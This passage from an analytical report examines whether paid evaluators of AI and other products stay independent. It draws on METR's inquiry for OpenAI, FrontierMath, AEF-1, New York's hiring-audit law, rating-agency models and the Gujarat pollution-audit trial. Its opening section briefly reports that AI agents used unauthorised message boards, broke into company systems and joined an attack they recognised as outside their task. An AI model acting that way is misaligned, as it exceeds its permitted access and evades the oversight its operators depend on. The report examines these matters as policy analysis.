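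OpenAI set many of the terms. It chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, and ruled out all others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had said in a public talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had broken into more of its own systems after 13 July, but this was also outside the scope. There was a reason for the end date, since Hugging Face reported that it cut off access to its systems on 13 July, and METR's evidence supported this. Even so, the limits focused the inquiry on the attack rather than on how OpenAI managed its agents before and after it.

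OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general terms of its arrangement with METR. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 word for word. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed their "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR disclosed all this and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

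OpenAI also chose to give METR more access than originally planned, which exposed the company to closer scrutiny. The original plan was for two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search.

### Being invited back

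METR had no legal right to investigate OpenAI and will have none if there is another incident. In a footnote to its report, METR acknowledges that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR says these considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

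METR's worry is partly about the public interest, since AI companies would be harder for anyone to oversee if they stopped inviting investigators. But donors also support METR partly because it can see things inside AI companies that other researchers cannot. If developers stopped inviting it, its donations might eventually fall, even though none of that money comes from developers. An evaluator that charges fees faces the same problem more directly, because losing access to a client would also mean losing the fee.

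The footnote shows that the relationship affected how METR wrote its report, but not whether readers came away with a milder view of the incident than they should have. To find out, someone would have to compare the published version with the private drafts, or give the same transcripts to investigators who did not need OpenAI to invite them back. The published findings were still unflattering to OpenAI. For example, hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task.

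METR has also criticised Anthropic, which gives it free tokens. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected to the reasoning and to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Free access therefore doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticising a developer. The review is weaker evidence about milder effects, such as whether an evaluator leaves out criticisms it decides are not worth a dispute, and those effects may differ between evaluators.

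Guaranteeing access in advance would give developers less power over evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that a contract specify what evaluators can see before their work begins, so that a developer cannot cut them off when they find something worrying. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls for written access terms that last several years. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish a critical report in the first year without immediately risking the next assessment, though it would still have to think about renewal.

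In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators closer access, embedding them in the companies with privileges similar to those of employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

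*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, as saying that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worried that auditors who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays find it harder to criticise them. This kind of capture could happen even if someone other than the company paid the auditors.

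### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI models. Epoch paid mathematicians to write original problems and kept most of them unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

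Many of the mathematicians who contributed to Epoch's work had not known that OpenAI funded it. After complaints appeared online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that it had told only some of them about funding from an AI company, and had not named the company. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

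OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and to check OpenAI's results, Epoch was preparing a separate set that the company would not see. But a developer that knows what is in a test can use that knowledge to decide which version of a model to release or which skills to work on, even if it never trains on the answers.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work, and it has since published what OpenAI owns and can see. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This did not prove that OpenAI's higher earlier figure was false, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems. Still, Epoch published a much less impressive score for its own funder's product. The main problem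 with FrontierMath was secrecy. The mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and for several weeks readers could not take OpenAI's role into account.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators with twelve member organisations, published a standard intended partly to prevent such problems, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The evaluators were therefore writing rules for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded the forum and chairs it. METR (2025) reported that its own staff had contributed to the standard.

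Under Section 2.2 of AEF-1, the developer of the system under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest. Its third item covers ownership of the evaluator, including any stake held by a competitor of the developer. The fifth covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

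The AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026 with more than 200 signatories. Under its conditions, frontier developers must not own or govern the organisations whose evaluators they embed. These organisations should have no other significant business with frontier developers, accept no fees or other rewards that depend on their findings, and keep full editorial control. The letter does not rule out an ordinary fee from the developer. Its rule on other business could exclude large consulting firms that sell AI products or advise developers, depending on what counts as significant.

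Bak-Coleman is the standard's most detailed critic. His first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced how money and staff move between developers, charities and evaluators. People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and his second essay is about what he thinks it misses.

Bak-Coleman objects first to the word "simultaneously". Someone could leave a developer on Friday, start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully report no simultaneous employment. So could someone with a job offer from the developer. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and one he cites asks about the past four years. His examples include an evaluator who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a METR report that covered it. Another evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company before it sold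 shares to the public. The checklist for that assessment recorded no simultaneous employment. His source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's assessment, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Another evaluator could meet the standard without disclosing such talks.

His second objection is that section 2.2 mentions only the developer under evaluation. If a competitor controlled the evaluator, the standard would require disclosure of the competitor's ownership stake but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as an example, but notes that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over it. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules for American heart-treatment guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. He also thinks AEF-1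 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure evaluators face to secure future access. This seems right, and a disclosure standard would struggle to fix it. Nearly every evaluator hopes that developers will invite it back, so disclosing this would not help readers tell a compromised evaluation from a sound one. Longer access agreements would help more, but developers would have to sign them.

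### Donors and effective altruism

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that an evaluator can meet the standard without disclosing that its donors own stakes in AI companies. He says billionaires invest in developers and also give to charities that fund evaluators. METR's stated ban on gifts from employees of frontier developers does not cover outside investors.

A donor with shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator found a serious problem. But this could influence a finding only if the evaluator knew about the shares and expected the donor to retaliate, or if the donor applied pressure. A developer that pays a fee knows what the evaluator found and can hire someone else. Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that these ties exist, but not that any donor used them to influence a finding. He says he is more concerned about the structure and public trust than about anyone's intentions.

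He uses a test from METR's own policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. He then asks how people would feel if oil companies, rather than AI developers, had the same network of charities and former employees around them. The comparison is a fair test of appearances, but it leaves out the fact that many of the donors support evaluators because they believe advanced AI is dangerous.

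Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to catastrophic risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that critics had singled out METR staff and other evaluators for their ties to the movement and to the companies they might police. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

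METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Strict rules against former employees would leave few people who understood the systems, at least for now. Requiring them to sit out assessments of their last employer for a year or two would sacrifice much less expertise.

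The two complaints describe opposite incentives. Someone who wants a job at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it, while an organisation that relies on donors worried about AI has a reason to find something worrying, and could be slow to report that a danger had turned out to be small. Taking donations instead of fees changes whom an evaluator has to please. Using several evaluators with different sources of income would help, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed more than one organisation and let the organisations explain where they disagree.

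### New York's audits of hiring software

These arrangements are voluntary and involve a small number of organisations. New York City has a compulsory system in which a much larger group of companies hire and pay their own auditors. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer can buy the audit or rely on one that the software's vendor bought, and must publish a summary of the results.

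The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the software, and it cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. It can still depend on them for fees and repeat business.

The required audit is mostly arithmetic. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the auditor divides 40 by 50 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.8 for women. Auditors make similar calculations by race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so auditors give no passing grade that an employer could pay for. This leaves them less room for leniency than they would have in judging whether an AI model is safe. Without a minimum, this law also doesn't stop an employer from publishing a very low ratio and continuing to use the software.

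Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, is ignoring the law, or bought an audit and disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

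The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about such software went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

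Neither study tested whether the auditors had been lenient, so New York's experience is little evidence of how fees affect an auditor's judgment. The failures occurred when employers decided whether they needed an audit and when the department failed to notice missing ones. The department's failure matters for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which relies on government to catch private regulators that do poor work. The department missed most of the potential violations when checking whether companies had posted audits on their websites, which is a far easier job.

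## What economic models predict

Economists studied paid assessors, mostly auditors and credit rating agencies, for decades before anyone proposed private regulators for AI. They usually assume that an assessor cares only about money and work out when it would still report honestly. Few real assessors are that cynical, but an arrangement that keeps even a cynical one honest does not depend on anyone's character.

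### What a bad report costs the assessor

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained how future income ties an auditor to a client. An auditor spends heavily in its first year on learning how the client's business works. It doesn't have that expense in later years, so it can charge more than the work costs and still be cheaper than a new auditor. DeAngelo called this surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor earns it only while it keeps the client, so the client can threaten to take away many years of it by switching auditors. The threat has limits, because the client would then have to put up with a new auditor learning its business.

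An assessor that has found a serious problem therefore has two amounts to compare. If it cares only about money, it will conceal the problem when

(rise in the chance of losing the client after a bad report) × (present value of the quasi-rents) > (chance of exposure) × (loss if exposed)

Suppose a developer pays an assessor $5 million a year for work that costs $4 million, leaving the assessor a quasi-rent of $1 million a year. If the assessor expects to keep the client indefinitely and discounts future money at 10% a year, that quasi-rent is worth $10 million today. Reporting a problem would raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 50%, so it costs the assessor 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, on average. Concealing the problem carries a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost the assessor $50 million in penalties and lost business. The average cost of concealment is therefore $2.5 million,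 which is less than the cost of reporting, so the assessor conceals the problem.

If the chance of exposure doubled to 10%, concealment would cost $5 million and the assessor would report the problem. It would also report the problem if the developer had no influence over who assessed it, for example because a public agency made each assignment and ignored the developer's wishes. A bad report would then not change the assessor's chance of keeping the work, so the assessor would lose no money by being honest, and even a small chance of exposure would deter concealment. The developer could still pay the whole $5 million. The conflict in this example comes from the developer's power to dismiss the assessor, and the fee matters because it determines how much the assessor has to lose.

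The assessor's incentive to report a problem also depends on how long it expects to keep the client. The $10 million figure assumes that a client who keeps the assessor this time will never leave. If the assessor instead had a 10% chance each year of losing the client for reasons unrelated to its findings, the future surpluses would be worth only $5 million. Honesty would then cost the assessor $2 million, and it would report the problem.

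### Why a handful of clients is a problem

DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones. An auditor with many clients earns quasi-rents from all of them, and it risks losing all of those quasi-rents if it covers up for one client. They work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught. In the example above, the $50 million could be half the quasi-rents from ten other clients of the same size.

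Now suppose the assessor has only three clients, all of them frontier developers on the same terms. Even if it lost all three after being exposed, it would lose $30 million, so a 5% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $1.5 million. Honesty would still cost $4 million, so the chance of exposure would have to be above 13% for honesty to be the less expensive choice. An assessor that specialises in frontier AI could easily be in this position because there are so few developers. A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients and so has much more to lose. But a partner in that firm whose pay depends on one developer may care more about that developer than about the firm's other clients.

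DeAngelo's argument also requires the other clients to leave once they learn of the cover-up. A company has a reason to leave a disgraced auditor, because investors will no longer trust the accounts that auditor signs. A developer that wants a lenient assessor has no such reason unless customers, courts or officials stop accepting the assessor's reports. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government would impose the loss of clients by revoking the regulator's licence. California can withdraw an IVO's designation, but the IVO may lose less because developers don't have to use a designated assessor.

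### Shopping among honest assessors

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the borrower that issues a bond pays for its rating, and under investor-pays, the investors who use the rating pay. Issuers can seek several opinions and use only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping.

Skreta and Veldkamp showed that shopping can bias published ratings even when every agency is honest. In their model, each agency's forecast is right on average. The bias arises because the issuer picks which forecast to publish.

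Suppose an AI system's correct safety score is 70, and every assessor is equally likely to give it 60 or 80. If the developer hires one assessor and publishes the result, the average published score is 70. If it hires two and publishes the higher score, it gets at least one 80 three times out of four, and the average rises to 75. With three assessors, the average rises to 77.5. No assessor has lied or favored the client, so a ban on contingent fees would not prevent the increase.

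Shopping inflates scores more when assessors disagree more. If the possible scores were 50 and 90, a developer with two assessors could publish an average of 80, which doubles the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. The products had become more complex, so honest opinions about them varied more. Testers have no settled method for measuring dangerous capabilities in AI, so their honest opinions may vary at least as much.

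Readers can correct for shopping if they know about it. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) describes a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which investors are fully rational. The published ratings are still too high, but investors allow for the opinions they haven't seen and pay the right price on average. To make the same correction for AI, readers would have to suspect that a developer with one good report might have commissioned others. The EU's ban on applying to two notified bodies at once would reduce this uncertainty, but California lets developers withhold bad results, so readers there would have to guess whether any exist.

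### Competition when buyers are trusting

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that can lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the investment, and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. The issuer never wants a bad rating published, so an agency that proposes one earns nothing.

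Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. If an investment with a falsely good rating defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore lies when its fee exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the future profits it would lose. This is close to DeAngelo's comparison, except that the agency is tempted by the fee for the current rating rather than by the client's future business.

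A false rating is worth more to an issuer when more investors trust ratings. Suppose an issuer would make $30 million by selling an investment unrated. With a good rating, it could make $80 million if every investor believed the rating, and proportionately less if only some did. If 60% of investors believe it, the issuer can make $48 million, so it would pay up to $18 million for a false rating. If 40% believe it, the issuer can make only $32 million and would pay up to $2 million. An agency that expects lying to cost it $10 million in lost reputation would therefore lie when 60% of investors are trusting, but not when 40% are.

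Bolton and colleagues found that over a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two rating agencies than with one. A second agency can give investors another opinion, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating, and the issuer can leave a bad one unpublished. When the researchers extended the model to two periods and worked out the value of a reputation instead of assuming it, a single agency was always better.

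In this model, competition does not necessarily make each agency more dishonest. A second good rating adds less value than the first, so issuers pay less for it and an agency gains less by lying. But an agency with a competitor probably also has smaller future profits to protect. The harm to investors comes mainly from issuers shopping for favorable ratings.

In other models, competition can help. In earlier work by the same three economists, banks both sold financial products and advised customers on them, and competition made their advice more honest. Wang and Xu (2015) found in *Race to the Top* that competition makes ratings worse when the issuer pays for publication, but improves them when agencies can publish ratings that nobody asked for. An AI evaluator can publish such ratings only for AI models that are already on sale.

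Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay for a rating before they see it, and publishing every rating they commission. In their model, advance payment removes the rating agency's reason to lie, and compulsory publication stops issuers from shopping for the best rating. California has adopted a similar payment rule but not the publication rule.

The model mainly covers a single sale, and payment in advance probably works less well when an agency hopes for repeat business. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that return often or bring large amounts of business. They also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less work into producing accurate ratings, so someone may need to check its methods.

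### When reputation fails

Rating agencies have often argued that they would never risk their reputations for one fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this defence in a model where an agency builds up a reputation over time. In the model, the defence holds only if the agency gets enough of its income from sources other than rating complex products. Once rating complex products becomes a major source of income, the agency always has some chance of being too lax, and it inflates ratings with certainty when its reputation is good enough.

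An agency in this model can therefore report accurately for years and then exploit the trust it has earned. Years of accurate reports from an AI evaluator would be weaker evidence of its future honesty than they appear, especially if the evaluator had never had a client worth lying for. An evaluator that tests only frontier models also has no simpler business to protect. A big consulting firm does, but its other income makes it more honest only if it would lose that income when caught lying.

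Reputation can also do less to keep ratings accurate when an industry is booming. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of reputation to a rating agency changes with fee income, default rates, expectations and competition to hire analysts. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms because fewer investments fail, which makes the inflation harder to detect, and because more investors trust the ratings. An AI boom might affect evaluators similarly, particularly if developers hire away their best staff.

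In Cole and Cooley's model (*Rating Agencies*, 2014), concern for reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, Cole and Cooley think regulators' reliance on ratings did more than issuer payment to distort ratings before the financial crisis. If a fund may legally buy only highly rated bonds, for example, issuers will pay for a high rating even if investors learn nothing from it.

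This argument is less reassuring for regulatory markets than for credit ratings in general. A developer would need its private regulator's approval to stay in good standing with the government, so it would pay for that approval even if nobody trusted it. The legal shield in the 2025 version of SB 813 would have created a similar demand for approval.

### Who should order the assessment

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh mainly study the risk that a rating agency will put in too little effort. In their model, a company wants investors to fund a project that may be good or bad. A rating agency can investigate the project, and the harder it works, the more accurate its rating, but nobody else can see how hard it worked. The agency cannot lie in the basic version, but the main results are the same when it can.

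A flat fee paid in advance gives this agency no reason to do any work, unless it is thinking about future business. The best contract pays only after the outcome that most strongly suggests careful work. That outcome is a good rating followed by success if the project looked promising at the start, and a bad rating if it looked poor. Either way, the agency is never paid for a good rating followed by failure.

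The payments in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model represent reputation and are not meant literally. An agency whose ratings prove accurate can charge more later. Actually paying private regulators of AI this way would probably break California's ban on contingent fees. It would also work badly for rare catastrophes such as biological attacks, because a year without one is little evidence of careful testing.

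In the model, ratings are most accurate when a planner who cares about the total benefit to everyone orders them, less accurate when investors do, and least accurate when the issuer does. These differences appear only when the average project is worth funding. In that case, the issuer could raise money without a rating, so it won't pay much for one, and the rater puts in little effort for a low fee.

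In one numerical example, a good project succeeds 90% of the time, a bad one succeeds 30% of the time, and success returns 1.8 times the investment. Investors would fund an unrated project if they thought it had more than about a 43% chance of being good. Above 43%, a rating agency paid by the issuer puts in less effort as that chance rises.

Payment by investors has its own problems. Investors order ratings even for projects so promising that the rating isn't worth its cost, and this waste can outweigh the gain in accuracy. They also need to keep the rating away from people who haven't paid, because otherwise everyone will wait for somebody else to buy it. Public AI safety reports would have the same problem, because most people would benefit from them without having a reason to pay.

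Under California's law, a developer can launch a product without an assessment, much as an issuer with good prospects can raise money without a rating. The model suggests that such a developer would pay too little for a thorough assessment. Requiring an assessment would remove the option of launching without one, and so should support higher fees.

Competition between assessors would push fees down again. When several agencies compete for an issuer's business in this model, they cut their fees and then put in less effort. This doesn't happen when the planner chooses, because the planner wants the most accurate agency, so a lower fee wins no business. This is another problem for Hadfield and Clark's idea that regulators can compete on cost but not on quality. Where government can't judge the quality of testing, that quality may fall even when every regulator reports its findings truthfully.

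Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also found that agencies may be slow to correct their mistakes. To encourage an accurate first rating, the contract has to pay an agency poorly once that rating proves wrong, which leaves the agency little reason to work hard on a revised one. A private regulator that had approved an AI model might similarly have little to gain from investigating new evidence that the model was dangerous.

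### A model of AI regulators

Bova and colleagues designed their model specifically for regulatory markets in AI. In the model, the government can't directly tell good testing from cheaper, poor testing, so paying every regulator the same amount on top of its fees would reward careless regulators as much as careful ones. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other kinds of government payment.

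The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Each company sees its regulator's decision and then chooses how to behave in a race to build a valuable new system. It can always take safety precautions, never take them, or take them only when its regulator tests well. In the main example, a company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of disaster. A good regulator has a 60% chance of catching such a company and slowing it to half the speed of a safe one. A poor regulator never catches any.

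Bova and colleagues focus on what they call the "dilemma zone", where companies gain by skipping precautions but society would be better off if they didn't. They use evolutionary game theory, in which regulators and companies tend to copy their more successful peers, to find out which behaviour becomes common.

Government can pay a bounty, which a regulator earns only when it catches an unsafe company. Alternatively, it can use a "vigilant" incentive, paying every regulator but taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. In the main example, good testing costs 1 unit more than poor testing and the government payment is 1.2 units. The regulator's profits are as follows, with the profit from poor testing and no payment set at zero.

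| How companies behave | Good testing, bounty | Poor testing, bounty | Good testing, vigilant | Poor testing, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying private regulators a bounty for catching violations gives them no lasting incentive to test well, although it looks efficient because government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they see that their regulator tests well, so a good regulator pays for testing but finds no violations and earns no bounty. It then stops investing in testing, and its clients go back to skipping precautions. Raising the bounty doesn't solve this, because a good regulator still has no violations to find.

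Bova and colleagues add that a regulator paid by bounty might exaggerate or invent violations. They also warn against judging regulators by how many violations they catch. If a record of catching many violations brought a regulator more work, it would act like a bounty and create the same incentive to exaggerate or invent them.

Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator gets paid for deterring violations as well as for catching them. If companies are safe only when testing is good, a good regulator keeps its payment and makes a profit of 0.2. A poor regulator misses its unsafe clients and loses the payment. Good testing is more profitable if g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²), where g is the payment, r_l − r_h is the extra profit from poor testing before any payment, and p_l is a poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the main example p_l is zero, so the payment must exceed 1.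 If poor regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

This does not produce good testing all the time. Once companies are in the habit of being safe, regulators can earn more from poor testing (top row of the table). Some regulators become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns and lasts until good testing becomes profitable again.

Bova and colleagues also compare this market with direct regulation by government. A government regulator that detected violations equally well would deter all the companies in the dilemma zone, whereas the market does not deter all of them. They still prefer the market on balance, because a government regulator in the model always tests well, even where companies' risks are small and society would gain from faster progress. Private regulators are more likely to give up in those cases because testing is unprofitable.

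That advantage matters less when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders. Bova and colleagues find that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. The model may therefore imply that a government regulator is better for biological weapons, if government can test as well as private firms can. Hadfield and Clark doubt that it can.

The vigilant incentive also depends on a very capable government. In the payoffs above, a regulator loses its payment every time it misses an unsafe company. If government discovered only one in ten of these failures, a poor regulator would keep its payment after the other nine, and the payment would have to be more than 10 units, instead of 1, to make good testing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that government would need to monitor AI companies independently and understand the most advanced systems.

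The model reveals little about the conflict of interest because companies are matched with a regulator and do not choose one. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that in a free market, companies would probably pay more to a regulator they expected to treat them favourably. This would make poor testing more profitable. For example, if leniency brought in 2 extra units of fees, the government payment would have to be more than 3 units to compensate. Bova and colleagues leave collusion and capture for future research.

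### What remains unknown about AI

For AI, nobody has measured most of the quantities these results depend on. The most important is probably the chance that someone exposes a bad assessment. Bond investors eventually learn whether a borrower has repaid, although it can still be hard to show that the rating agency lied. A dangerous capability that an AI evaluator missed might never come to light. If it did, the developer might by then have changed the model so much that nobody could say what the evaluator should have found.

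There is also no good estimate of how much a critical report raises an AI evaluator's chance of losing a client, or of how often evaluators withhold criticism for fear of losing one. To find out, researchers could assign evaluators to developers at random and compare their reports with those of evaluators the developers chose, much as economists have done with factory inspections.

The effect of competition depends partly on who reads the reports. Government experts who can see the full evidence may resemble the sophisticated investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, while customers who see only a certificate are more likely to be trusting. Competition would therefore be more dangerous if developers used assessments mainly to reassure customers.

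Bova and colleagues' case against bounties depends on another untested assumption, that developers can tell how good their regulator's testing is before they decide how careful to be. This seems plausible for a developer that has worked with the same regulator for years, but less so for a surprise inspection or a new testing method. If developers couldn't tell, some would skip precautions under a good regulator and get caught. A large enough bounty could then make good testing profitable.

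## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the checker

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator in that Indian state. About half of 473 industrial plants were assigned pollution auditors at random instead of choosing their own. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal than auditors hired by the plants.

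### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to give up a client after three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and its reports for other plants could become void. In principle, this penalty was severe, much like losing all other clients in DeAngelo's theory. But the Board gave most audits only a formal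 review because it already believed they were unreliable.

Prices suggest that many plants were not paying for real measurements. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. California's law lets IVOs charge "reasonable market rates", which would do little to ensure honest audits in a market like this one, where the going rate was too low to pay for them.

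The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting the plants unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.

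In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so average pay did not change.

### False readings and real pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without telling the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

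The legal limit for particulates, a harmful component of smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Many auditors were evidently making up readings that were low enough to be legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed compliance.

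In the treatment group, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5% of readings. Some auditors still cheated. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, but back-checks found only 14% there.

The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant they had been assigned than at one that had hired them. The evidence is less certain when the comparison also uses back-checks, because far fewer plants had them. In that comparison, the estimated improvement within the same firm was about half of the original underreporting, and it could have been due to chance.

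About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But in the journal article, water pollution accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and the change in air pollution is too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the control group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

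The share of readings within legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The Board rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An accurate AI assessment might similarly change little if government ignored all but the most alarming results.

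The trial also tested more frequent inspection by teams of retired Board staff. According to a preliminary analysis in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), these visits raised the number of inspections from about two to four per plant each year. Plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

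### Which part of the reform worked

The trial changed who paid the auditor, who selected it, how much the auditor earned and who checked its work, all at the same plants. It therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment by the plant. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

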